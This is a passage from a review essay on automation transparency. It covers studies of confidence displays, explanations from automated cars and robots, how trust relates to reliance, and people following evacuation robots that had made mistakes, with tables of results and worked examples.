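In the second experiment, participants had information about both the original route and the alternative. Showing them the machine's reasons then helped little, and seemed to harm the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* concludes that the right amount of detail may depend on the person and what they already know.

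The strongest recent case against transparent displays comes from the US Army. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 Army aviators, who had an average of about 2,600 flight hours. At a desktop simulator, they had to watch warning lights, answer radio calls, track a target and balance fuel tanks at the same time. When software estimated that their workload was too high, it either offered to take over a task (a voluntary handover) or took it over without asking (a forced one).

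In half of the sessions, an additional panel showed the aviators' estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would act, and let them adjust some of the software's settings. In the other half, they saw only the switches for each task. In Lyons's terms, the panel mainly provided robot-of-human transparency, since it showed the software's estimate of the aviator's workload. The comparison therefore tested something quite different from the effect of displaying reasons for a route.

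Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and impaired situation awareness, and they recommend hiding it by default. The averages they print support this only in part. (They print multitasking efficiency as a negative number so that higher always means more workload. The table below removes the minus sign.)

| Average | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
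|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Understanding of the situation (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Foreseeing what comes next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The aviators understood the situation less well with the panel, especially when handovers were forced. But their workload ratings hardly differed, and they scored higher on multitasking and foresight with the panel. Vogl and colleagues interpret the multitasking and foresight differences as advantages of hiding the panel, so either the averages or the interpretation must be wrong. The foresight score was also a narrow measure. One question asked how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating.

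The experiment showed more clearly that aviators understood the situation better when they could decide whether to hand over a task. This was true with and without the panel, which had no significant effect on trust. The experiment tested only 24 people, for ten minutes in each condition, so it is weak evidence for hiding information from pilots in general.

### Why the reviews disagree

Reviews of this research reach very different conclusions. A 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens found large gains in accuracy from transparency. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, reviewed five early studies, including the first reports of Mercado's, Stowers's and Wright's work, and found that showing the machine's reasons generally improved performance but that adding further detail sometimes worsened it. Results for trust and ease of use were inconsistent.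 Uncertainty information, for instance, made the software seem easier to use in one study and harder in another.

In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude from ten studies that transparency improves task performance on average. The average effect may still be positive, and Rajabiyazdi's method assumes that the true effect varies from one system to the next.

Even if transparency helps on average, its effect may vary enough between systems that a designer has good reason to test a particular display. Suppose, with invented numbers, that transparency improves performance by 0.4 standard deviations on average, but that the true effects differ between systems with a standard deviation of 0.5. If those effects follow a bell curve, transparency will make performance worse in about one system in five.

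Part of the disagreement comes from which studies the reviewers included. According to Rajabiyazdi's slides, *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Sargent and colleagues covered 81 studies. Rajabiyazdi accepted only randomized controlled trials that compared displays in predefined ways. Of the 46 experiments that qualified, 30 measured task performance, but many reported results that were incomplete or in an unusable form. The slides describe a comparison between two displays that differ only by one added type of information. An experiment that adds reasons, forecasts and uncertainty together could easily find a larger difference.

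A stricter selection makes the studies more comparable but leaves fewer of them, so a real benefit is harder to detect. If researchers tend not to publish experiments that found no benefit, pooling the published ones will exaggerate the benefit. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for this bias or assessed the studies' quality, so the sceptical result is provisional too.

The reviews also measure different things, so they could judge the same display differently. Sargent and colleagues' large gains were in accuracy, but a display can improve accuracy and slow people down, as Stowers and colleagues' did. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) tested transparency in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. In Rajabiyazdi's summary, as the automation became more capable, disclosing information about it led to the worst performance but better calibrated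 trust.

"Transparency" also covers very different displays, such as a reason for avoiding a road, the age of a fog report and a graph of a pilot's workload. Rajabiyazdi asks whether reviewers are comparing "apples to bananas". In Rajabiyazdi's own experiment, 24 chemical engineering students used a machine-learning aid to judge the condition of parts in a hydraulic system. The aid showed which sensor readings had counted most, the rules it had applied, or both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that these explanations improved performance, trust, workload or decisions about relying on the aid. The students may have had little knowledge of their own to check the explanations against, whereas Mercado's participants had information that the software lacked.

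The frequency of failures during the test may matter even more. Let *e* be the share of a machine's proposals that are wrong, *a* the share of correct proposals that the operator accepts and *b* the share of wrong ones that the operator rejects. If rejecting a wrong proposal always leads to the right choice, the operator decides correctly in

(1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *b*

of all cases. Suppose that showing reasons raises *b* from 40% to 80%, but that the extra detail occasionally confuses people, so that *a* falls from 95% to 94%.

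| Wrong proposals | Correct decisions without reasons | Correct decisions with reasons | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 8, as in Mercado's experiment | 74.4% | 88.8% | +14.4 |
| 17.5%, as in Gegoff's experiment | 85.4% | 91.6% | +6.2 |
| 1% | 94.5% | 93.9% | −0.6 |
| None | 95.0% | 94.0% | −1.0 |

The same display, used in the same way, looks excellent in an experiment where the automation often fails and slightly harmful in one where it never does. On these figures, the display improves accuracy only if more than about one proposal in 41 is wrong. An experiment without failures can reveal the drawbacks of showing reasons, but not how reasons help people catch errors. Wickens and colleagues raised the same objection to the nuclear study of degrees of automation.

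Many real machines fail far less often than three times in eight, so the large gains in the laboratory may not carry over to them. But accuracy counts all mistakes equally, even when some do much more harm than others. If accepting a wrong proposal does 100 units of harm and rejecting a correct one does 1, showing the machine's reasons reduces the expected harm per decision from 0.65 to 0.26 units, even when only 1% of proposals are wrong.

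This calculation assumes that operators keep reading the reasons. If they check less as failures become rare, *b* will fall back towards 40%. A laboratory study lasting one afternoon cannot measure that decline. Lyons also advises caution about brief studies of newcomers to a robot, since people who know it well may perceive it and rely on it quite differently.

### Time, clutter and the choice of detail

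Even a display that improves decisions can take more time than an operator has. In a 2014 study by Helldin and colleagues, information about the accuracy of sensors helped people classify targets correctly, but they took longer and had a higher workload. In Gegoff and colleagues' study, participants with extra information took an average of 3.6 seconds longer to make a correct decision. That delay is small for a single mission, but it would add up to about 22 seconds for a pilot who must redirect six aircraft at once, as in Sadler and colleagues' study. Explanations in a moving car have to fit into even less time.

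Designers can save operators time by adding the information to a display they already watch. In one design described by Chen and colleagues, the size and opacity of a vehicle's icon on the map show how soon it could reach a target and how well suited it is to the job. An operator who has learned these codes can compare several vehicles without reading any text. Too many codes would make the display as hard to use as a page of text.

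Designers can also let operators choose how much they see. Vogl and colleagues recommend this for Army aircraft, with the additional panel hidden during demanding phases of flight and available on request. Operators know better than designers how busy they are at a given moment, and the RoboLeader experiments suggest that people differ in how much detail helps them.

The weakness of this approach is that an operator has to suspect a problem before asking, and a wrong proposal usually looks much like a correct one. In the example above, opening the reasons for one proposal in five, chosen at random, would raise the share of wrong proposals rejected from 40% to only 48%, compared with 80% if the reasons were always visible and always read. Vogl and colleagues compared a panel that was always visible with one that was always hidden, so they did not test how often pilots would open the panel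 themselves or whether they would do so at the right moments.

As a compromise, the display could always show a brief forecast and automatically add the reasons when the forecast is poor. The drone's screen might normally show only the route, the arrival time and the chance of keeping enough battery in reserve, then add the wind readings if that chance fell below 95%. This would reduce clutter on routine flights, but the forecast would miss anything the software failed to account for. Without a report of the gusts, the screen would show the direct route with a high chance of success and keep the reasons hidden.

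## Displays of the machine's confidence

A drone's screen might display the machine's confidence as a 92% chance of landing with enough battery in reserve. Designers add such figures hoping that operators will check the machine's work when confidence is low and rely on it when confidence is high.

A confidence display works only if the confidence shown follows the machine's real chance of success and operators act on it. Whatever operators do instead of relying on the machine must also work better than the machine would have. These conditions held in some experiments but not others, which probably explains much of the disagreement in the results.

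### Pilots and drivers who saw the machine's confidence

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested 30 instructor pilots in a simulator with a moving cockpit. Each pilot flew 28 approaches with a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice. Wing ice and tail ice can call for nearly opposite responses, and the wrong response can cause a stall. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half had a graph of its current confidence.

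The pilots with the graph had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response did not work.

The graph in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore et al., 2024) was unusually informative because the aid was right 89% of the time when it showed high confidence but only 25% of the time when it showed low confidence. Many pilots reported rejecting all low-confidence advice. With two responses to choose from, rejecting this advice would be right three times out of four without any checking, but pilots would also lose the quarter of it that was correct.

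Helldin and colleagues (2013) showed some drivers in a simulator bars representing the automated car's uncertainty. These drivers took control sooner when they needed to than drivers without the bars, even though they had spent less time looking at the road. They also trusted the car less. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) signaled uncertainty with a simple symbol that had human features. The symbol improved drivers' situation awareness and left them more time before a collision when the automation failed, but unlike the bars, it raised their trust.

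*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) points out these opposite effects on trust. They are less puzzling if the change in trust is only a by-product of the display. Drivers handled the critical moments better in both experiments, and a display can help drivers do that whether it makes them trust the car less or more.

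Confidence displays also have drawbacks. In a simulator study by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), *Automation Transparency*, drivers who were shown the car's level of uncertainty adjusted where they looked to match it and took over more safely. But the display also significantly increased their workload and interfered with the other tasks that an automated car is supposed to free them to do.

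Drivers who are absorbed in something else may not look at a display. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) tested 215 people who watched entertaining videos in a simulated car while remaining responsible for taking over. One group had a bar near the video that showed the car's uncertainty, another had the video stop in uncertain situations, and a third had both. Stopping the video led people to divide their attention between the road and the screen, and adding the bar strengthened this effect. With the bar alone, people monitored slightly less well than with no display.

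Some newer work combines confidence with other information. In *Increasing system transparency through confidence information in cooperative, automated driving*, Peintner, Manger and Riener (2025) displayed the car's decision along with its confidence, to make the car's next action easier to predict.

### Experiments in which confidence made no difference

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, compared information given before a task with confidence ratings given during it. Students steered a simulated ship through 40 encounters with another vessel, 32 of which required a turn. Software called Caskade recommended a direction, and the students had eight seconds to follow the advice or choose their own course. They had learned a simplified version of the international collision rules, which favoured turning right to pass behind the other ship. Caskade's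 recommendations also depended on the distance between the ships and the length of the detour, so it sometimes recommended turning left.

The first experiment had 72 participants, and Caskade was right on 28 of the 32 turns (87.5%). The researchers told participants beforehand that its recommendations took the collision rules into account. They compared the results with an earlier study in which the aid ignored these rules.

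| Share of advice that students followed | Earlier study | With the rules included and explained |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice to turn left | 48% | 61% |
| Wrong advice | 85% | 68% |

Both changes are in the right direction. A student who knows that the software has considered the rule has less reason to reject advice that breaks it. But the researchers had changed Caskade's calculations as well as the instructions, and the two studies had different participants, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the explanation. The evidence for greater compliance is firmer than the evidence on safety, which is inconsistent. Pharmer and colleagues report larger passing distances than before in the results of their first experiment, but conclude in their general discussion that safety did not improve.

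In the second experiment, 56 students received the same kind of explanation, and half of them also saw a confidence figure beside each recommendation. Caskade was now right on 24 of the 32 turns (75%). It made more mistakes when turning left and turning right were almost equally safe, and it displayed lower confidence in those encounters.

| Difficulty | Encounters | Confidence shown | Advice that was correct | Advice that students followed, both groups |
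|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Moderate | 11 | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Hard | 12 | 65–69% | 58% | 64% |

The confidence figures had no significant effect on compliance, safety or trust. Students who saw the figures followed 75% of the recommendations to turn, compared with 72% for students who did not. When Caskade was wrong, students who saw its confidence followed it 61% of the time, compared with 51% for the others. That difference was not significant either, but it is no evidence that the figures helped people catch errors.

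One possible reason is that Caskade's displayed confidence varied by at most 15 percentage points while its accuracy varied by 42 (see table), so the figures badly understated how much better the advice was in easy encounters than in hard ones. Students also saw a score after each encounter, and Pharmer and colleagues think they learned from these scores that the advice was worse in hard encounters. If so, the confidence figures added little. Even in hard encounters the advice was right 58% of the time, so rejecting it would help only a student who could do better than that alone.

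Tatasciore and colleagues used a display with a wider range. In their experiment, 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing between two uncrewed vehicles with the help of software that was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, the software labelled its advice "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The students had learned in training that these labels meant the advice had a 90% or 60% chance of being right, and each label appeared about equally often.

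The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload, trust or ease of use. But when a label showed that the software was only somewhat confident, the students took longer, reported more workload, and rejected more of its advice. They caught more of its errors but also rejected more of its correct advice, and they were no better at telling the two apart.

General suspicion of a machine's advice can be useless at one confidence level and valuable at another. Suppose an operator rejects ten more recommendations in every hundred, chosen at random. If 60 in 100 are correct, the operator avoids four errors but rejects six correct recommendations. If only 25 in 100 are correct, as with the icing aid's low-confidence advice, the same extra rejections avoid seven or eight errors and lose only two or three correct recommendations. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots could therefore benefit from knowing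 that confidence was low without finding out what was wrong, whereas Tatasciore's students had to find the error.

In half of the missions, the display included the software's calculation, so students warned of low confidence could have checked the figures more closely. Displaying the calculation improved accuracy, mainly because students accepted more correct advice, but it helped no more when they also had the confidence labels. The students slowed down as predicted, but their judgement did not improve, which fits poorly with the idea that low confidence makes people check more effectively.

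Busy operators might benefit more from seeing the machine's confidence. Tatasciore and colleagues note experiments in which people doing another task at the same time performed better with three-level alarms, such as "OK", "potentially too high" and "too high", than with two-level alarms. Someone with no spare time may need the machine to indicate where to look, while a student with a single task can inspect everything.

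### Prompts for people who rely too much or too little

A machine can also monitor for poor reliance and prompt the operator. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants whose trust was inappropriate received trust-calibration feedback telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The feedback did not make their use of the advice more accurate or increase the benefit of showing the software's reasoning.

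Okamura and Yamada had better results with a similar idea in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*. Seventy people used a simulated drone to look for potholes, and could either inspect the road themselves or leave it to the drone's automatic inspection. When their choices suggested that they trusted the drone too much or too little, they saw a simple cue. The cues significantly improved calibration in both directions.

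The tasks may explain the difference. Okamura and Yamada's participants could act on a cue just by switching between manual and automatic inspection. Participants in the 2025 study had to decide whether a particular recommendation was wrong, and a reminder to be careful contains no information about that.

### Why trust and reliance come apart

Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) later reviewed experiments that measured both trust and reliance, which it calls dependence, and found that people who trusted automation more did not necessarily rely on it more.

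Patton's 2023 dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, which contains an earlier version of the review, gives an average correlation of 0.15. This means the two measures share about 2% of their variation (the square of the correlation). Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, though the highest came from an experiment with only six people. Pharmer and colleagues found stronger correlations of 0.45 in their first experiment and 0.59 and 0.67 in the two groups of the second. Even a correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in compliance unexplained.

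Operators compare the machine with themselves when deciding whether to use it. Suppose Ana thinks an aid is right 80% of the time and expects to be right 90% of the time without it, while Ben puts the aid at 70% and himself at 50%. Ben has more reason to use the aid, even though Ana trusts it more. In Patton's experiments, people used automation more when their trust in it was high and their confidence in themselves was low.

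Operators' reliance on software also depends on their circumstances. A dispatcher with eight vehicles to route may follow the software's plan despite doubts about it, because there is no time to work out a better one. Patton expected workload to weaken the link between trust and reliance, but the few studies that varied workload gave mixed results.

Making automation more reliable increases both trust and reliance, but Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance. A new display could likewise change operators' questionnaire answers much more than it changes how they use the machine.

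Trust may still matter. The correlations compare different people, and one person's 6 out of 10 may be another's 8. The link could be closer within one person, who may watch a machine more carefully on a day when it seems less trustworthy. Patton found a somewhat stronger link between trust and monitoring. People who trusted automation more tended to look at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31, but that average comes from only three correlations in two small studies.

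The driving-simulator study *How Can I Trust You?* can track such changes within one person because drivers rate their current trust in the system eight times during each drive. Drivers also have YouTube videos to watch on a tablet.

### Numbers, bands, colours and "unable to judge"

A landing drone could show its confidence in several ways.

| Format | What the operator might see | Main weakness |
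|---|---|---|
| Number | Chance of a safe landing: 83% | Can look more precise than the evidence behind it |
| Band | Fairly confident (70–90%) | Treats 71% and 89% alike |
| Colour | Landing area shaded amber | Has no obvious meaning until the operator learns the code |
| No estimate | Unable to judge: no previous landings on snow | Appears only if the machine recognises that it lacks evidence |

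More precise formats have not proved more useful. Tatasciore and colleagues describe experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people used an automated aid to judge whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. The aid expressed its certainty as a rating, as a ratio such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage. None of these formats improved people's use of the aid.

Words take less effort to read than numbers, but people may not know where one category ends and the next begins. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore taught participants the percentage each label stood for. An operator without this training might take "somewhat confident" to mean anything from 40% to 80%.

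Colour has some support as a way to show uncertainty about how other road users will move. Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) ran two online video studies, with 280 and 238 people, and found that colour conveyed uncertainty best. Participants watched videos instead of driving, so the results are evidence about how easily people understand a display, not about whether they would take over in time.

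The position of the display matters because a dashboard symbol does not show what the car is unsure about. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* describes a design that overlays the car's classification of the scene on the driver's view. The overlay improved situation awareness without changing trust or mental load, but in another study the paper describes, displaying the predicted paths of other road users increased mental load.

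An automated car can signal uncertainty through its motion or on an external display. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) compared the two with pedestrians deciding whether to cross in front of the car. The display, which showed the car's confidence, conveyed uncertainty better than changes in motion did, and pedestrians preferred it. They also viewed the car more favourably when it displayed higher confidence, which gives its maker a reason to overstate the car's confidence.

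The option "unable to judge" distinguishes an unknown risk from a known one. A drone that has tried to land on wet grass 200 times and succeeded 100 times can reasonably display 50%. A drone that has never landed on snow might also display 50% because its software has to produce a number. The operator could plan around the known risk on wet grass, but on snow would be wiser to postpone the landing or try it where a crash would do no harm. Pharmer's display always gave a percentage and Tatasciore's always gave one of two labels, so neither experiment shows how people would respond to a machine that gave no estimate.

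### When the displayed confidence is wrong

A badly calibrated confidence display can be worse than none. Suppose a robot crawls through a pipeline and checks 200 welds for cracks with an ultrasonic sensor. The sensor has good contact with the metal on half of the welds, and the robot classifies 95% of those correctly. Contact is poor on the other half, and the robot classifies only 55% of those correctly. The operator cannot tell how good the contact is but can inspect any weld by hand with 80% accuracy, and does so whenever the robot's expected accuracy is below 80%.

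| Display | Confidence with good contact | Confidence with poor contact | Operator's choice | Welds classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (operator knows the 75% average) | – | – | Inspect every weld by hand | 160 |
| Calibrated | 95% | 55% | Inspect by hand where contact is poor | 175 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 85% | Leave every weld to the robot | 150 |
| Underconfident | 75% | 55% | Inspect every weld by hand | 160 |

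With the overconfident display, the operator follows the same sensible rule as before and gets ten more welds wrong than with no display. The underconfident display does no harm here, but the operator loses all the help the robot could have given.

The overconfident figures are still lower where contact is poor, so an operator who learned that "85%" really means 55% could use them to classify 175 welds correctly. If somebody reported the results, 45 mistakes in 100 welds would soon reveal the overconfidence, but it might go unnoticed on a machine that rarely fails.

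Two driving-simulator studies suggest that the accuracy of a confidence display matters in practice. In Lee and Pitts, *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, 20 people drove a partly automated car whose displayed confidence did not always match its reliability. When the two matched, people trusted the car more and made more correct decisions about taking over. The sample is small, but the result fits the weld example.

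*An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications* (Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues, 2016) examined notices that an automated car was performing below its best but could still drive. The 34 volunteers sometimes had to take over because the car was starting to drift out of its lane. When the notices perfectly matched the need to take over, fewer drivers responded late. When the match was poor and drivers saw no reason for the drift, they were least likely to take over before it began, and some responded later. Tijerina and colleagues discuss this as a "cry wolf" effect, in which unnecessary warnings teach people to ignore the necessary ones. Drivers still judged the notices useful and acceptable in every condition, even when the notices were a poor guide.

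## Explanations of actions and failures in cars and robots

An operator can tell from a low confidence figure that a machine may be having trouble, but not what the problem is. An explanation can identify the problem by stating why the machine acted, will act or failed. Many messages that people call explanations do not give a reason, so it helps to distinguish what the machine is doing, why it is doing it, and what it could not do.

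Suppose the car in the dusk example detects the mattress and starts to brake. It might also steer around the mattress, but dirt on a side camera prevents it from checking the next lane.

| Content | Message | What the driver learns |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Braking" | The car is slowing down deliberately, for an unknown reason |
| Reason | "Object in lane" | Where to look. If the lane is empty, the car is braking by mistake |
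| Limit | "Cannot check left lane" | The car will not steer around the object, so any swerve is up to the driver |

Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, draws a similar line between disclosing information and clarifying it. "Braking" only discloses.

Giving all three messages aloud would take about three seconds. At 30 metres a second, the car would cover 90 of the 120 metres to the mattress in that time. With so little time, a designer often has to choose one message.

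### "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known experiment on this choice. In a simulator, 64 students drove 12 kilometres in a car that braked automatically when a collision was imminent, for example when someone stepped into the road. About a second before it braked, one group heard what the car was about to do ("Car is braking"), another heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both in one sentence, and a fourth heard nothing.

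Students who heard only the action ("Car is braking") ran over the edge of the road most often, 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only the action made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive even about steering, which was still their job. Drivers who heard the reason, with or without the action, rated the car as more intelligent, helpful and reliable.

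This is weak evidence for a rule about safety. Koo and colleagues recorded six measures of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and only excursions over the road edge differed significantly. If messages had no effect, six independent tests would still produce at least one "significant" result about a quarter of the time. Other writers also often cite the study as showing that drivers dislike hearing both messages. Koo and colleagues do report this, but the group they describe as feeling worst has the higher score on an index where higher is supposed to mean better, so either the scoring or the conclusion must be wrong.

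Koo's later dissertation, *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, added two experiments in a real car on public roads, with messages on a screen. Drivers strongly preferred to be kept informed, and advance alerts eased their anxiety, but too much information overwhelmed them.

### Before or after the action

In Koo's simulator, every message came before the car acted. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) varied the timing. Its 32 participants each took four trips of six to eight minutes in a simulated car that did all the driving. On one trip the car gave no explanations. On the others, it explained each unexpected manoeuvre seven seconds beforehand, explained it within a second afterwards, or announced it and then asked for permission.

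Participants trusted the car most when it explained its actions in advance. Explaining afterwards did not raise trust above the level with no explanation. Asking for permission did not help either, perhaps because participants rated the car that asked as less intelligent than the one that only explained in advance. The timing of the explanation had no significant effect on anxiety or workload.

Du and colleagues think earlier studies disagreed partly because they gave explanations at different times. Explanations before an action had raised trust, while a 2018 study by Körber and colleagues found no significant increase when takeover requests were explained afterwards. But drivers in Körber's study felt they understood the system and its reasons better, so operators may still learn something from a late explanation that they can use on the next trip.

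The participants in Du's study never had to drive, so the results concern attitudes rather than safety. Each trip also had different events, such as an oversized vehicle on one and a stopped truck on another, which may explain some of the difference in trust.

Many hazards also allow less than seven seconds' notice. To give that much notice at 30 metres a second, the car would have to detect the hazard and choose a response more than 210 metres away. That is feasible for a change of route or a slow lorry on a straight road, but not for a mattress that becomes visible at 120 metres. The manoeuvres that most need explaining are often sudden, so the car can explain them only during or after the event.

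### When the explanation is wrong

All these messages were true, but *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) tested false ones on 232 people, who watched short videos from inside a simulated self-driving car. Each person saw nine situations three times, with the same driving but a different explanation each time. In one version the explanation was correct, for example that the car was braking because a pedestrian was crossing. In another the reason was wrong (a cyclist instead of a pedestrian). In the third the action was also wrong, for example when the car said it was merging right but was only slowing down.

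| Average rating | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car, not take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Confidence in the driving fell by almost half, although the driving never changed. Confidence fell further when the announced action would have caused a crash if the car had carried it out.

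The loss of confidence that Kaufman and colleagues call surprising may be sensible. Suppose one car in ten has faulty perception, and a faulty car gives a wrong reason 30% of the time, while a sound car does so 2% of the time. After a single wrong reason, the chance that the car is faulty rises from 10% to about 63%. If the car confuses a pedestrian with a cyclist, the passenger then has good reason to watch it more closely. But if a separate program writes the explanations and makes as many mistakes in sound cars as in faulty ones, the chance stays at 10% and the mistake is no reason to lose confidence. People in the experiment could not know which kind of car they were watching.

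Participants judged videos and could not take control, so the last row of the table shows what they thought they would do. They were also paying attention and could compare three versions of the same event, whereas a passenger who hears one explanation while reading may not notice that it is wrong. Kaufman and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabitza and colleagues, on a task other than driving, in which non-experts tended to believe wrong explanations.

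### Showing what a robot could not do

When a robot fails, an observer may not know what it was trying to do. A robot arm that has gripped a cup and stopped moving might be trying to lift it, push it or hold it still. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) describes a way for a robot to use motion to show both what it is trying to do and what is stopping it.

The method applies when the robot's hand is stuck because the cup is too heavy or the door is locked. The software calculates how the hand would have moved if the task had been possible, and makes other parts of the robot imitate that movement. For the cup, the hand stays still while the elbow rises. The robot makes this attempt quickly, returns at normal speed, and repeats the sequence twice more.

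To choose the movement, the software searches for the sequence of arm positions ξ that minimises

*c*(ξ) + (1/λ) × Σ ‖ξₜ₊₁ − ξₜ‖²,

while keeping the hand in place and avoiding collisions. The second term penalises abrupt movements, and λ sets how much that matters. The first term, *c*, is low when the elbow, shoulder and base move as the hand should have. Each of these parts earns a score that the software subtracts from *c*:

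(distance the part moves) × (distance the hand should have moved) × (cos θ)ᵏ,

where θ is the angle between the two movements. Suppose the hand should have risen 20 centimetres. If the elbow rises 15 centimetres straight up, it scores 15 × 20 = 300. If it moves 25 centimetres at an angle of 45 degrees, it scores about 354 when *k* is 1, so the software would prefer a large diagonal movement that looks less like lifting. When *k* is 3, the value Kwon and colleagues used for their five tasks, the diagonal movement scores only about 177 and the straight one wins.

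They tested the new movements with 120 people, who watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of the five tasks. Half saw the new movements, and the other half saw the robot repeat the failed action, which was the usual approach. In the first group, 95% picked the right goal from four options, compared with 60% in the second. The movements helped most when the robot was trying to push a shelf, because the failed action alone revealed little about that goal.

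People found the cause harder to identify. When they ranked five possible causes, the true one rose from an average rank of 3.02 to 1.98. It ranked no higher, partly because "the robot was not strong enough" describes a heavy cup nearly as well as "the cup was too heavy" does, though either answer would be enough for someone deciding whether to empty the cup.

The method can explain only a narrow range of failures. A movement cannot show that a camera failed to detect the cup, or that the robot's grip is slipping. The robot also has to identify why it is stuck, and it may fail to do so for the same reasons that it misjudges its own competence.

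Words can cover more kinds of failure. In 2021 Devleena Das, Siddhartha Banerjee and Sonia Chernova studied which descriptions help people without technical training fix the problem when a household robot fails to pick something up. The most useful descriptions gave both the circumstances of the failure and the steps the robot had already completed. If a robot cannot fetch a carton of milk, a bystander who reads "Pick-up failed" has to guess why. A bystander who reads "Found the milk, but it is too far back to reach" can rule out a problem with the camera and see that moving the carton forward might help. The researchers also trained a model to write such messages, and these worked as well as the ones people had written, even for failures in an office that the model had not encountered.

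An operator who is far from the robot cannot move the carton and may not have a clear view of it. Verhagen designed a system for a robot that helps firefighters search smoke-filled buildings, where steering by camera is difficult. The robot proposes where to go next and explains why, so a firefighter who knows the building can object to a poor destination before the robot drives there by itself. The system needs further development, and its users need training.

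### People who follow a robot that has already erred

Understanding a robot's failure may not make a bystander more careful about that robot. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), 26 people followed a robot to a meeting room, one at a time. For half of them, the robot performed badly on the way. When a smoke alarm went off minutes later, the robot pointed to an exit, and all 26 people followed its guidance.

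Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, steered by a hidden researcher. Its mistakes included entering the wrong room and circling there twice. When participants opened the door to a corridor full of artificial smoke, the robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had used to enter. In further trials, researchers told some participants that the robot had broken down. Only obvious errors during the emergency made people question it, and even then some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

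The robot gave no reasons. Its label, its lights and the lack of time seem to have been enough to make people follow it. The researchers suggest that people treated it as an authority. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* adds the less worrying possibilities that participants guessed they were in no danger, or followed out of politeness or to complete the experiment. Only 13 people had seen the robot err, and with a sample that small, the true share who would refuse to follow it could be as high as one in five even if none of the 13 refused.

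A larger experiment had a similar outcome. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm without warning during what participants believed was a different study. A robot offered to lead them to a distant and less familiar exit, and about 95% followed. People have been much less willing to follow robots in on-screen simulations. In an earlier simulation by members of the same group, only 12% followed a robot that had made mistakes, but an animated crowd running the other way gave them an alternative.

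According to Research & Development World, Robinette concluded that robots need to be able to tell people when not to trust them. Such an explanation has to make people less willing to follow the robot, whereas most researchers who study explanations have hoped to make people more willing.

### Do explanations inform or persuade?

Critics argue that explanations make people more willing to go along with a machine, whether or not it is right. If so, an explanation may do harm when the operator should step in.

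In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) tested this in the simulation with the animated crowd. They recruited 240 people online and varied the message the robot displayed after leading them on a pointless detour.

| Message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None (from an earlier experiment) | 12% |
| An invitation to follow | 22% |
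| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The third message sounds like a reason but contains no information. It is based on a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people complied with requests that came with empty reasons. Here the empty reason attracted barely more people than the plain invitation, and even the rise from 12% to 25% was not statistically significant. The real reason worked better than the plain invitation, so people did respond to the content.

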